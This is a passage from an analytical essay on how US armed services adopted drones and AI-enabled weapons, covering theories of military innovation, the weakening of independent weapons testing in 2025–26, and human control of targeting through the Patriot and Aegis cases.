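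On 1 May the Air Force began its 24th patrol, passing a Pentagon goal of reaching 21 by 2010, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predator combat air patrols double in 1 year*. The speech came too late to explain this increase, but months of private pressure may have contributed to it. In June Gates forced out Moseley and the Air Force's civilian head. The main reason was mistakes with nuclear weapons, but frustration over drones was also a factor, according to Grant's (2020) *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015*.

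Gates had less success changing how the Air Force flew its drones. In the April speech he suggested that the service might have to rethink which missions required certified pilots, but it kept using certified pilots. In 2010 he directed nearly $50 million toward better software to let one person control several aircraft. Scharre (2014), who had worked on drone policy in the defense secretary's office until 2013, reports in *How to Lose the Robotics Revolution* that the Air Force had still not complied four years later. A secretary could count patrols every week, but better control software depended on years of work by a service that considered it a low priority.

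Grant concludes from such episodes that civilian leaders no longer have the power over the services that Posen's theory attributes to them. The patrol figures suggest a narrower conclusion, that civilian pressure probably accelerated a change already under way, but it did not overcome a belief about who should fly.

### Rival organizations or competing norms

Caitlin Lee, a RAND political scientist who coauthored its study of Air Force innovation, attributes the service's "uneven and halting" approach to Predator to competing cultural norms. In *Reluctant innovators*, Marc DeVore (2020) argues that Air Force and naval aviation leaders never chose to put drones ahead of crewed aircraft, and that politicians lacked the expertise to make them do so. In his account, the leaders gave way because of competition from outside their organizations, by the CIA, the Army and the Navy's surface-ship officers.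 This extends the theory of interservice competition to rivals outside the military, such as the CIA, which may adopt some technologies faster because they have fewer layers of management.

The dates support DeVore's account of how Predator began and who came to own it. The CIA bought drones before the Air Force showed much interest, and Fogleman acted when another service might have taken the mission. The dates give less support to DeVore's account of the decision to arm Predator. Jumper announced his plan nearly two months before the CIA's director agreed even to unarmed Predator flights over Afghanistan, and his reason was Kosovo. The hunt for bin Laden explains the rush to arm the drone in 2001 better than it explains the original idea of arming it. DeVore also underrates the role of civilians, since Deutch specified the new drone's range, altitude and payload in his first memo.

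Rivalry can explain why the Air Force wanted Predator, but not why it gave the aircraft to pilots and then offered them so few commands. Lee notes that until the Air Force began adding bases in 2016, the only wing a drone pilot could hope to command was at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. A wing is a large unit, and commanding one is a usual step toward becoming a general. In early 2018, less than 24 years after Predator first flew, the Air Force announced a date for retiring it. Even an officer commissioned on the day of that flight would probably not yet have made general. AI weapons may become obsolete faster, so a career path tied to one system would be of little use to the officers on it.

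Lee's account is hard to test because competing norms could explain either enthusiasm or resistance. Comparing two services with nearly the same aircraft is a better test of culture's influence.

### Predator and Gray Eagle

The Army's Gray Eagle, which grew out of a drone called Warrior, looks almost identical to Predator and uses the same basic technology. Scharre describes how differently the two services used them as of 2014:

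| | Air Force Predator | Army Gray Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator** | An officer trained as a pilot | An enlisted soldier |
| **Controls** | A joystick in a mock cockpit | A console for telling the aircraft where to go |
| **Take-off and landing** | A pilot flew them | Automated |
| **Location** | Mostly the United States, with a small launch crew abroad | The war zone |
| **Several aircraft per person** | A low priority | Two per operator, planned for 2015 |

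Comparing the Army with the Air Force helps separate culture from ease of automation. Drones could already take off and land automatically, and the Army let them, while the Air Force kept an admired task for people. The Army's Gray Eagle was a later design, so part of the difference may reflect the cost of changing the Air Force's older aircraft. That cost would not explain why the Air Force also declined to pay for better multi-aircraft control. Some in the service regarded aircraft flown that way as "out of control." There was also a more practical objection, because early experiments had overloaded operators and frustrated them with poor displays.

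The Army preferred to deploy drone operators with their aircraft, so it needed about two more operators at home for each one abroad. An internal study in 2011 found that operators could fly extra missions from the United States between deployments, at little cost, but the Army did not adopt the idea. Scharre attributes this partly to culture, because soldiers believe that soldiers go to war. The Army also feared that if it flew drones as the Air Force did, it would have to hand them over to the Air Force. Culture and rivalry both favored the same choice, so we cannot tell from this case how much each mattered.

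Accident rates would help show which arrangement was safer, but Scharre gives none for either aircraft, and his argument concerns cost and coverage. The fleets differed in age and hours flown, so a fair comparison would need each one's accident rate per flight hour, with landings counted separately. Rates can also change a lot between versions of the same drone. Grant cites 363 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours for the first version of the Navy's Pioneer, an older drone, and 139 for the next, compared with a traditional standard of 15 to 25. A new system's accidents are therefore weak evidence about whether a person or a computer should fly it.

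Culture mostly affected whether people kept control of flying the aircraft. Both services kept people in charge of firing weapons, and flying a drone manually adds little to anyone's power to authorize an attack or understand the intelligence behind it. The number of aircraft per person matters more, because an operator watching two drones has less attention for each. By keeping a pilot for every aircraft, the Air Force may have preserved some useful supervision. If so, that supervision was largely a by-product of how pilots saw their job, and would last only as long as they saw it that way.

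### The Navy's strike drone becomes a tanker

The Navy came closer to buying an attack drone that could fly without a pilot at the controls. Its X-47 program began in 1999 and produced an experimental jet that could land itself on an aircraft carrier. The planned successor was the Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike aircraft, or UCLASS. Officers could not agree whether it should mainly conduct surveillance or mainly attack well-defended targets. The Navy dropped it and put much of the technology into the MQ-25 Stingray, which refuels other aircraft in flight.

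Refueling is support work that does not compete with strike pilots, so the outcome fits the cultural forecast. Officers told Grant that aviators were strongly biased toward crewed aircraft. Navy pilots gain status from their graded carrier landings, and an aircraft that landed itself would reduce that status. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Unmanned Future Threatens Pilot Identity* finds a precedent in naval aviators' rejection of an uncrewed antisubmarine helicopter that the Navy used in the 1960s.

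Money is a plausible rival explanation to culture. From about 2009 the Navy's carriers had serious problems with their reactors, catapults and elevators. Deployments grew longer, which wore out the fighters too, and then defense budgets fell. The Navy therefore had good reason to avoid an expensive aircraft whose purpose its own officers disputed. Culture better explains why the version that survived was a tanker. The tanker has still been slow to arrive, and at a Hoover Institution event in March 2025 Horowitz described it as only partly deployed.

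The Navy's case also involved control over force. One captain told Grant that the technology in an armed drone had to be foolproof and keep a person involved in using its weapons. Grant points out that the armed forces already use many weapons that nobody can call back after launch. The Navy was therefore holding an aircraft to a stricter standard than a missile. That standard would have protected human control, but also protected aviators from a competitor. To tell the motives apart, a forecaster can check whether the same officers demand as much of weapons that don't threaten anyone's career.

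### Beliefs, identities and ten programs

At the same Hoover Institution event, Schneider and Macdonald said service identity mattered more than the beliefs about technology and casualties that their book describes. Those beliefs mattered most where identity gave little guidance. In their account, the Air Force accepts drones more readily than other services but prefers drones that do what it already values in fighters. The Navy is the hardest to influence, because its aviators, submariners and surface officers argue mainly with one another. Schneider expects the Marine Corps to be the most willing to adopt large numbers of cheap drones, although it depends on the Navy for money.

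They also found that beliefs from experience, such as officers' fear of casualties after Vietnam, lasted longer than ideas learned from studies and courses. Identity had less influence during war but usually regained it in peacetime. This suggests that a campaign in which officers have relied on AI software will change a service more than a strategy document will.

Reviewers have challenged the explanation. Wes Hutto, writing for Air University, found the causal argument ambiguous, because wars often seem to drive decisions that the book credits to influential individuals. Coventry objected that the book hardly discusses the CIA, which leaves its thesis untested on Predator. Rhodes wanted more on commanders' demand for Predator, since it could stay over an area longer than crews in ordinary aircraft could. DeVore's evidence makes Coventry's objection especially serious, because if an intelligence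 agency drove much of the change, the identities of the four services cannot explain it alone.

Grant, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, made the most systematic comparison. He chose five Air Force and five Navy programs from 1991 to 2015, leaving out Army programs, secret programs and small drones. He rated each program as high-, medium- or low-end by its autonomy, performance, mission, technology and payload. He classed the outcomes as rejection, weak adoption or strong adoption. Strong adoption meant the drone entered a core combat branch and substantially changed that branch's staffing or organization.

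| | Air Force | Navy |
|---|---|---|
| **High-end** | DarkStar, X-45 | X-47, UCLASS |
| **Medium** | Global Hawk, Reaper | Fire Scout, Triton |
| **Low-end** | Predator | Pioneer |

The services rejected all four high-end programs. The Air Force adopted Reaper, Predator's larger successor, more strongly than any of its other drones. Every adopted program had a clear problem to solve, mature technology and steady funding. Grant found that institutional factors such as budgets and personnel policy had the most influence overall. A crisis could outweigh these factors, but only for months. Culture mainly affected how strongly a service embraced a drone it had already accepted.

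This pattern is evidence against accounts that make culture the main cause, but it does not refute them. The high-end drones threatened pilots most, but they were also the hardest to build and had no agreed enemy to justify them. With only four such programs, Grant cannot separate these causes. He also had to use his own judgment about how much each factor mattered, and he acknowledges that he interviewed many of his Navy sources because they were available at his own school. His findings support Rosen on careers, since acceptance grew when respected mid-level officers took command of drone units, and again when officers from the new career fields gained rank. But they contradict Rosen's view that budgets had little influence on innovation.

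### Scorecard

| Theory | What it predicted | What happened | Speed or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Civilian intervention** | Worried leaders speed up adoption | Deutch started Predator. Patrols grew faster under Gates, but growth began before him | Speed: mostly right |
| | Human control follows what civilian leaders want | Gates questioned the need for pilots, and the Air Force kept them | Control of flying: mostly wrong |
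| **Interservice competition** | Services rush to claim a shared mission and cut short their tests | The Air Force sought Predator when the Army might get it, then used an office exempt from most testing | Speed: right. Control: consistent, but urgency also explains it |
| **Intraservice competition** | A service changes slowly until specialists can rise | Predator spread within a decade, but its pilots long had only one wing to command | Speed: right about the institution, not the equipment |
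| **Organizational culture** | Services keep people in admired roles | Air Force pilots kept flying by hand, the Army automated flight, and the Navy's strike drone became a tanker | Control of flying: mostly right. Control of force: barely tested |

No theory did well at predicting both speed and which human roles would last. The best way to forecast speed is to ask first whether commanders have an urgent problem that a rival organization is already working on. Civilian pressure then helps to estimate the pace. Culture is the better guide to which human roles will last, as long as the forecaster doesn't assume that those are the roles that make a weapon safe.

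Agreement with the record should count for less than a correct forecast made in 1993, because anyone applying the theories today knows what happened. The cases also overlap, since Predator, Reaper and Gray Eagle came from one company, and the Air Force and Navy strike drones shared a program for a time. Much of the growth took place during wars against enemies with weak air defenses, so it is weaker evidence about peacetime than the number of programs suggests.

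The drones' low level of autonomy is a more serious limit. On a scale from 1 (remote guidance) to 10 (fully autonomous swarms), Grant places almost all the drones in the study at level 3 or below. Only the X-45 and X-47 were meant to reach level 6. Moving the pilot from the cockpit to the ground kept a person in the decision to attack, whereas an autonomous weapon can remove that person. The Air Force and Navy dropped their two most autonomous strike designs before they had to decide how much human control to keep.

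## Judging whether testing requirements will hold

The Air Force armed the Predator drone through an office that could skip most formal testing. Whether AI weapons get closer scrutiny will depend partly on who wants independent testing and how much power they have. In the United States, the demand has come mainly from Congress, its auditors and a few Pentagon officials. In two disputes in the 1980s, the Army resisted outside tests of weapons it badly wanted.

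### How Congress came to require independent tests

Operational testing means trying a weapon under realistic combat conditions with ordinary troops. It assesses whether the weapon would be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its specifications, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from POGO, a group that campaigns for stricter testing.

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after a 91–5 vote in the Senate. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote that Congress acted because M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Army's Sergeant York air defense gun had done badly in tests (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the nominee, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test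 and Evaluation Office*. The director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress, which makes it harder for a service to hide a bad result.

Sergeant York was a radar-guided gun on a tank chassis, meant to protect armored units from aircraft and helicopters. The Army bought it through an accelerated program. Army test agencies independent of the project manager would normally have checked its reliability, but the Army canceled the government's reliability tests, according to *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability*, a 1983 report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The contractor and the project manager directed some tests together, and the independent agencies would have to wait for the first production guns. GAO took the cancellation as a sign that the prototype still had serious deficiencies. Some officials in the defense secretary's office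 who had supported initial production were also worried.

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the Sergeant York gun in August 1985, after further trials persuaded him that it was not worth the cost. The contractor was already building production guns, so the trials prevented only some of the waste. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) examined whether the Army should use the same accelerated approach for other weapons.

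The second dispute concerned the Bradley, an armored vehicle that carries infantry. Colonel James Burton, an Air Force officer working in the Pentagon, wanted testers to fire real weapons at Bradleys loaded with fuel and ammunition. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) found that the Army's first phase of tests did not realistically show how vulnerable the vehicle was or how many casualties were likely. The Army had gathered too little information, and its test conditions had influenced the outcome. For the second phase, GAO recommended that the defense secretary evaluate the Bradley's vulnerability using both live-fire tests and the Army's vulnerability models, with more up-to-date stand-ins for enemy weapons. That phase began in March 1986, but a later GAO report found that the Army had suspended it because of a disagreement with the Defense Department. Production continued meanwhile, and a Los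 Angeles Times opinion article, *We're Being Shortchanged on New Army Vehicle*, complained that the Army would finish combat testing only in 1988, after taking delivery of nearly all 6,882 vehicles.

Congress required live-fire tests by law in 1986. Each program must pay for the tests from its own funds, according to the text reproduced by the National Academies. The defense secretary could waive them only by certifying to Congress, before full-scale development began, that they would be "unreasonably expensive and impractical." This deadline prevented a secretary from canceling the remaining tests after bad early results. But the president may suspend the requirement in war or mobilization, when the pressure to field weapons quickly is greatest.

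GAO's *Army's Modifications To Improve the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's Survivability, Reliability, and Performance* (1987) reported that the Army had decided to store the Bradley's ammunition differently because of the results of Burton's tests. POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits* also credits the tests with better armor and fire protection, and with saving American lives, though the design changes are better documented than the number of lives saved. The law did not end the arguments over testing. GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987) found the Pentagon's joint tests of armor two years behind schedule because of a dispute over their aims and methods.

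Burton resembled the maverick officers in Posen's theory, except that he worked with civilians to scrutinize a new weapon rather than promote one. The Army's leaders were enthusiastic about both weapons and hostile to outside tests of them. Resistance to a new weapon is therefore different from support for testing, and a forecaster has to look for evidence of each.

### When resistance strengthens testing, and when it weakens it

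Skeptical users can force a program office to prove that its product works. Steckler describes a warship captain who delayed installing an AI-based software update during the Navy's fighting with the Houthis in 2024 because of uncertainty about using the system in combat. If many captains did this, the developers would have to show them convincing test results.

But test results can satisfy only some skeptics. CNAS's *Institutional Roadblocks to the Defense Department's Adoption of AI* (2020), citing a RAND study, lists both distrust of the technology and people's fear of losing their value to the organization. Good results may overcome distrust, but they would increase the anxiety of someone who fears being replaced. Asking officers what evidence would change their minds is a simple way to tell which concern they have.

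Users' doubts also have to reach someone who can act on them. From 2014 the Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, which were harder to launch and could not fly in some weather that the Apaches could. Some units began leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed, but the Army continued the program until 2025. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. The crews had in effect tested the idea and rejected it, but their superiors had no good way of learning this and rewarded units for persisting.

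Independent reviewers can force a program to deal with such doubts. The director of testing can refuse to approve an operational test plan for a program the office oversees. Rank also matters. According to the GAO findings that Warren and Norcross quote, the office's senior civilian executives had put it "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programs.

The same power makes reviewers easy to blame. A leader who wants a weapon quickly may not be able to tell a sound objection from an obstructive one, and may respond by weakening all reviewers. Officers who use tests to stall a weapon they dislike can therefore damage testing for every other weapon.

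Services can also avoid reviewers by changing how they buy. The Pentagon's "middle tier of acquisition" is a pathway for fielding new weapons quickly. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that Congress gave the testing office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programs. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110. Its staff told GAO that the services could use the pathway to avoid certain tests, though this does not prove that any service has done so. The incentive is clear enough that GAO asked whether explicit requirements are needed to ensure that the office oversees such programs.

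### The 2025 cut to the testing office

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the testing office to reduce its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant functions that affected the department's ability to deploy weapons rapidly. He also ended the office's contractor support within seven days and estimated the total saving at more than $300 million a year.

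The sources disagree about how many people the office had before the cut. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) cites a defense official's count of 94, including 82 civilians. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) cites GAO's figure of 126 authorized civilian positions, 106 of them filled. Depending on the starting figure, the office lost between 63 and 76 percent of its civilians.

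GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks down authorized civilian positions by area. The figures total fewer than 126 positions, so they probably omit some, but they show what happened after the cut.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
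| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

The office had regained about a quarter of the lost positions by January 2026. Cyber assessment had nearly recovered, which may help with AI software. Land warfare, which probably covers many of the drones that ground troops will use, had barely a quarter of its former positions.

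The cut may also have made the office less independent. Hegseth's order raised the military share of the staff from about an eighth to a third. These officers will return to their services, where promotion boards may hold an unwelcome test report against them.

The office's workload fell by less than its staff did. Its oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Breaking Defense reports that some programs left the list because the Pentagon had canceled or merged them, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. The remaining staff told GAO they had more programs than before, programs outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when the contract for managing the data stopped.

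One of the resulting gaps was in electronic warfare expertise. This matters for autonomous drones, which are supposed to keep working despite jamming. A tester without that expertise might not know whether a trial had used realistic jamming.

Hegseth's stated reasons may be incomplete. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites sources who said the cut was at least partly a response to the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the president's planned missile defense system. The sources are anonymous, but their account fits the pattern of the 1980s, when the people who most wanted a weapon tried to limit its tests. In 2025, however, a civilian leader weakened the testing office, and no public evidence shows that the services asked for it.

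Congress has defended the office, with limited success. The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to perform the office's legal duties. Warren and Norcross argued that GAO's findings show the department is not meeting this requirement. By 31 July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. These reports were the best regular source for outsiders on whether weapons pass their tests. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes the lawmakers' demand for an explanation.

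The 2025 cut is strong evidence that leaders in a hurry will weaken reviewers. It's weaker evidence about the consequences, because GAO relied mainly on staff members' accounts of the risk and did not identify a faulty weapon that reached troops because of the cut. The lack of reported failures is only slightly reassuring, though, because staff warned that shortfalls might go undocumented. GAO also found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes.

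### The November 2026 counter-drone memo

Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 5 November 2026 puts pressure on officials who decide individual requests. Unauthorized drones had been flying over US bases in growing numbers, and he wrote that protection against them would not be delayed by "self-imposed restrictions." According to Vincent, officials must now record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work.

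This does not abolish any review, and it could improve some of them, since an official who has to explain a delay may notice that a form has been sitting on a desk for no reason. But an official who refuses a request creates a report that goes to the organization trying to field these weapons, while one who approves an unsafe request has no duty to record a "risk of action," such as an interceptor falling on houses or a jammer disrupting civilian aircraft. Cautious officials will therefore find it safer for their careers to approve doubtful requests.

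The corrected memo also sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. An earlier version routed them through a deputy general counsel for the drone programs. This may be only an administrative change, since the general counsel still receives the reviews. It would matter more if the task force could alter a review or hold it back.

There are no public figures yet on how officials have responded. The most useful would be the share of requests they refused before and after the memo, along with any accidents involving the approved weapons. A fall in refusals by itself could mean that officials had stopped making either pointless objections or valid ones.

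### Which barriers protect safety

In a 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler sorts the barriers to military AI into eight kinds, using autonomous drones as the main example. He wants to reduce most of these barriers, but to modernize testing and oversight rather than eliminate them. The verdicts below extend his argument to all eight kinds.

| Barrier | Example | Protects safety or only causes delay? |
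|---|---|---|
| **Technical problems** | Object detection small enough to run on a drone performs about 30 percent worse than the laboratory version | Neither: the limit is real, and fielding the drone anyway passes the risk to troops and civilians |
| **Cultural inertia** | The Army saw drones as helpers for helicopter pilots | Mostly delay, though skeptical crews can expose faults |
| **Bureaucratic processes** | Two offices shared responsibility for buying one armed drone, the Switchblade | Mostly delay, except for checks of technical data and minimum standards |
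| **Political obstacles** | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring Global Hawk | Mostly delay, but public pressure can also produce safeguards |
| **Industrial challenges** | US manufacturers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals | Delay |
| **Testing and evaluation** | The Navy's MQ-8C Fire Scout helicopter drone first flew in 2013 and was ready for operations in 2019 | Protects safety if the tests are realistic |
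| **Integration** | Units must train operators and keep drones clear of other aircraft | Both: training and airspace rules prevent accidents, while poor organization only wastes time |
| **Human oversight** | Pilots waited from five minutes to an hour for clearance to fire, depending on the war | Protects safety if the person approving uses the time to check |

Most of the barriers that only cause delay have little to do with testing. A defense secretary could therefore speed up adoption considerably without cutting testers, for example by giving one office responsibility for each drone or finding new battery suppliers. Cutting testers is quicker and needs fewer people to agree, which may be part of its appeal.

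It's also easy to blame testing for delays it didn't cause. The Army's THAAD missile defense system started trials in 1995, failed for years and reached the field only in 2008. The manufacturer told Congress that the failures came from rushed development and poor quality control, problems that the trials revealed. But a long test program doesn't guarantee good tests. The Navy's Fire Scout spent six years in development and assessment, but after several accidents in 2020 the Navy stopped flying it for months, and in 2024 it chose to give the drone up.

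Too little testing can also waste a purchase. The Switchblade performed poorly in Ukraine, in part because its early trials had not prepared it for the heavy jamming there. The Pentagon later chose it for Replicator, a program that was supposed to deliver thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 but delivered only hundreds.

### Software that changes after the test

The Bradley tests could remain informative for years, because a shell would do much the same damage to the same armor, but test results for an AI system may be out of date by the next update. If a trial takes six months and the developer updates the software every month, the testers will be reporting on a version that troops no longer use. Hegseth's demand that the department be able to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of release makes this problem harder.

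Testing only the changed part is not enough, because changes in one part of an AI system can affect others. Steckler cites what researchers call a "seesaw effect," in which fixing one problem creates another. In one case, autonomous vehicles trained on crash data learned to swerve so aggressively that they crashed more often.

A full retest can require thousands of trials. To be 95 percent confident that a targeting system makes a serious error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 engagements, testers need about 3,000 realistic trials without a single such error. A system with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 3,000 (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the system changes every month and the old trials no longer count, testers need about 36,000 trials a year.

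No army can run that many field trials, so armies would have to do much of the testing in simulation. Software engineers already rerun a standard set of tests automatically after each update, which catches known faults that return. But developers who know the test set can tune a system to pass it, and a simulation includes only the enemy tricks that its designers thought of. An AI surveillance camera once failed to detect US Marines who had concealed themselves in cardboard boxes or posed as trees. An enemy who finds a similar trick can make a system less reliable even if nobody has changed its software.

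Testing has to continue after a system enters service. A sensible arrangement would combine automatic tests for every update, field trials for major changes, and monitoring in combat, with a quick way to return to the previous version. Directive 3000.09 already requires further testing of autonomous weapons after changes, but someone has to decide which updates are major enough to need a field trial. If the program office decides alone, it can avoid outside scrutiny by describing a large change as several small ones.

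Pentagon policy has been slow to adapt. In December 2025 GAO found that the department's policies for its main purchasing routes largely omitted practices suited to rapid updates, such as involving testers from the start. GAO reported that the department fully agreed with seven of its 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five. By August 2026 the department had not addressed any of them, according to Warren and Norcross. Reformers are therefore right that the old system fits AI badly, which is a reason to test differently. Doing so would require more specialists than the office has now.

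### The cost of slow approval

People who want faster approval reply that troops can also die because of delays. In Iraq and Afghanistan, US troops urgently requested vehicles that could survive roadside bombs. According to Steckler, the delays lasted years and led to the deaths of hundreds of soldiers and marines. A similar argument applies today to bases with no protection against drones, because a counter-drone weapon that works most of the time may be much better than none.

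Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system. It now takes as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that troops weren't worried about receiving technology that failed: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

That works well when a weapon is cheap, a person controls it and the people using it can see its faults. A pilot knows at once when a drone loses its signal, but a unit may never learn that its software mistook a civilian truck for a military one, and the people who know have no way to report it. Troops can also be stuck with a faulty weapon, as Marines in Vietnam were with the early M16. During the Second World War, the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production and lost more of them to engine problems than to the enemy.

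The reply is therefore strongest for simple defensive weapons used under attack and weakest for systems that choose targets where civilians are present. Even for defensive weapons, the delay of the mine-resistant vehicles is not an argument against independent testing, because Steckler does not attribute it to testers. A fair comparison would estimate how many people a particular review endangers through delay and how many it protects by finding faults.

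### What to expect

Independent testing will most likely remain a legal duty for the largest programs, because only Congress can repeal that duty and it has recently tried to strengthen the testing office. But independent testers will probably examine a smaller share of AI weapons than of older ones, because many AI weapons are cheap, change often or enter service through the rapid pathway, where the office now oversees about one program in seven.

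This forecast would look too pessimistic if Congress required oversight of rapid programs and withheld money from those that avoided it. A general instruction to fund the office adequately has not been enough. The forecast would look too optimistic if large AI programs began moving to the rapid pathway shortly before their operational tests were due.

The clearest evidence would come from a case where a service and the defense secretary both want an AI weapon that the testing director judges unready. If the service and the secretary delay fielding until the developer fixes the faults, the testing requirement still has force. If they field the weapon under a waiver or as a prototype, the requirement is weak even if the law has not changed.

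## Judging whether human control of targeting will hold

Even a well-tested system will sometimes recommend the wrong target, so someone has to be able to reject its recommendations. Armed forces usually promise only that a person will have to approve each attack. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE sets out the Israeli position that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. An army can follow that rule and still leave the commander no practical way to reject an attack.

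To refuse a recommendation in practice, an officer needs time to examine it, some information from outside the software, and superiors who will accept a refusal without punishing it. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, quotes a longer list from the scholar Elke Schwarz that adds adequate testing, trained operators and a system whose behavior people can predict. Armed forces have to arrange most of this long before an attack. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), arguing that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service. That is true of the design, but commanders can still change the staffing, the pace of work and the response to a refusal.

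Concern for status makes officers more likely to defend their right to approve than their ability to refuse, since an officer who loses half the analysts keeps the same rank and authority to approve. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, also warned that officers can approve the use of weapons they do not trust. An officer's signature is therefore poor evidence that anyone exercised judgment.

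### Patriot and Aegis

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis are air defense systems that track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors toward them. Both can fire without an operator's approval, though a person can still halt the engagement. According to CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, the two services treated autonomous firing very differently.

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot missile system cannot fire until an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot from the late 1970s, recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly and misidentification is more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984,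 it instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

That changed with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for semi-automatic mode, so crews switched to automatic, and the Army was very confident in the system after the war. Hawley warned about this confidence in a 1992 paper, but the Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. By 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to CSET.

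In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The first was a British Tornado, which the system had classified as a missile that homes in on radars. Commanders then ordered launchers into standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but not fire until someone had checked again. Soon afterward, radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that they should prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor struck a Navy F-18.

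The second shooting happened despite a safeguard that commanders had added to prevent such incidents. The officer had the authority to hold fire but either did not know what the order would do or forgot under pressure. CSET also reports that in some of the friendly-fire incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, which requires human approval to fire, and a person approved the attack on a wrongly identified track. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. In his experience, officials accepted little more than "a warm body" at the controls as meeting the official requirement for "positive human control."

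Missiles were also much rarer than aircraft, so even a small error rate could make most of the crews' missile warnings false. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon advisory board's count of nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days. If the system had mistaken only one sortie in 4,000 for a missile, it would have produced about ten false alarms alongside the nine real attacks, and a crew that trusted every warning would have been wrong more than half the time. The Army's own inquiry criticized training that emphasized "rote drills," which would not have taught crews to recognize this problem.

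Navy crews learned to rely more on themselves. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, and they can do it manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be malfunctioning. Aegis crews can also turn on some automatic functions separately, including identification within a chosen area, whereas Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing. Some of the control that CSET credits to the Navy's policies may therefore result from the software's design.

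Distrusting the machine did not always help, however. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a descending military one. The training manual appeared three years later, so it is not evidence of how the Navy had prepared that crew. But the shooting shows that people under stress can reject correct information from a machine and make a worse decision themselves.

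In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) attributes both the *Vincennes* and the Patriot shootings to flaws in how the armed forces buy and develop software. He also examines the 2017 collision of the USS *John McCain*, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. Hawley partly agrees with Ding. He says program offices evaluate systems so late that they have little time or money left to redesign them. If Ding is right, better training alone would not remove all of the danger, and early independent testing would matter more.

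The most effective refusal came from another service, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units' operations. After the second shooting, it took away their authority to fire, even in self-defense. Its own pilots were at risk, and it did not have to persuade the Army. But crews often could not have obtained permission in time to stop a ballistic missile, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. By luck, no more missiles came. The Army later added checks on engagement decisions and taught trainees to question the system's identifications. In 2017 Hawley still found the training too short, and crews testing new software still made similar mistakes when events did not follow the script.

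### The West Point experiment

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject the advice when it is right. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured both among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

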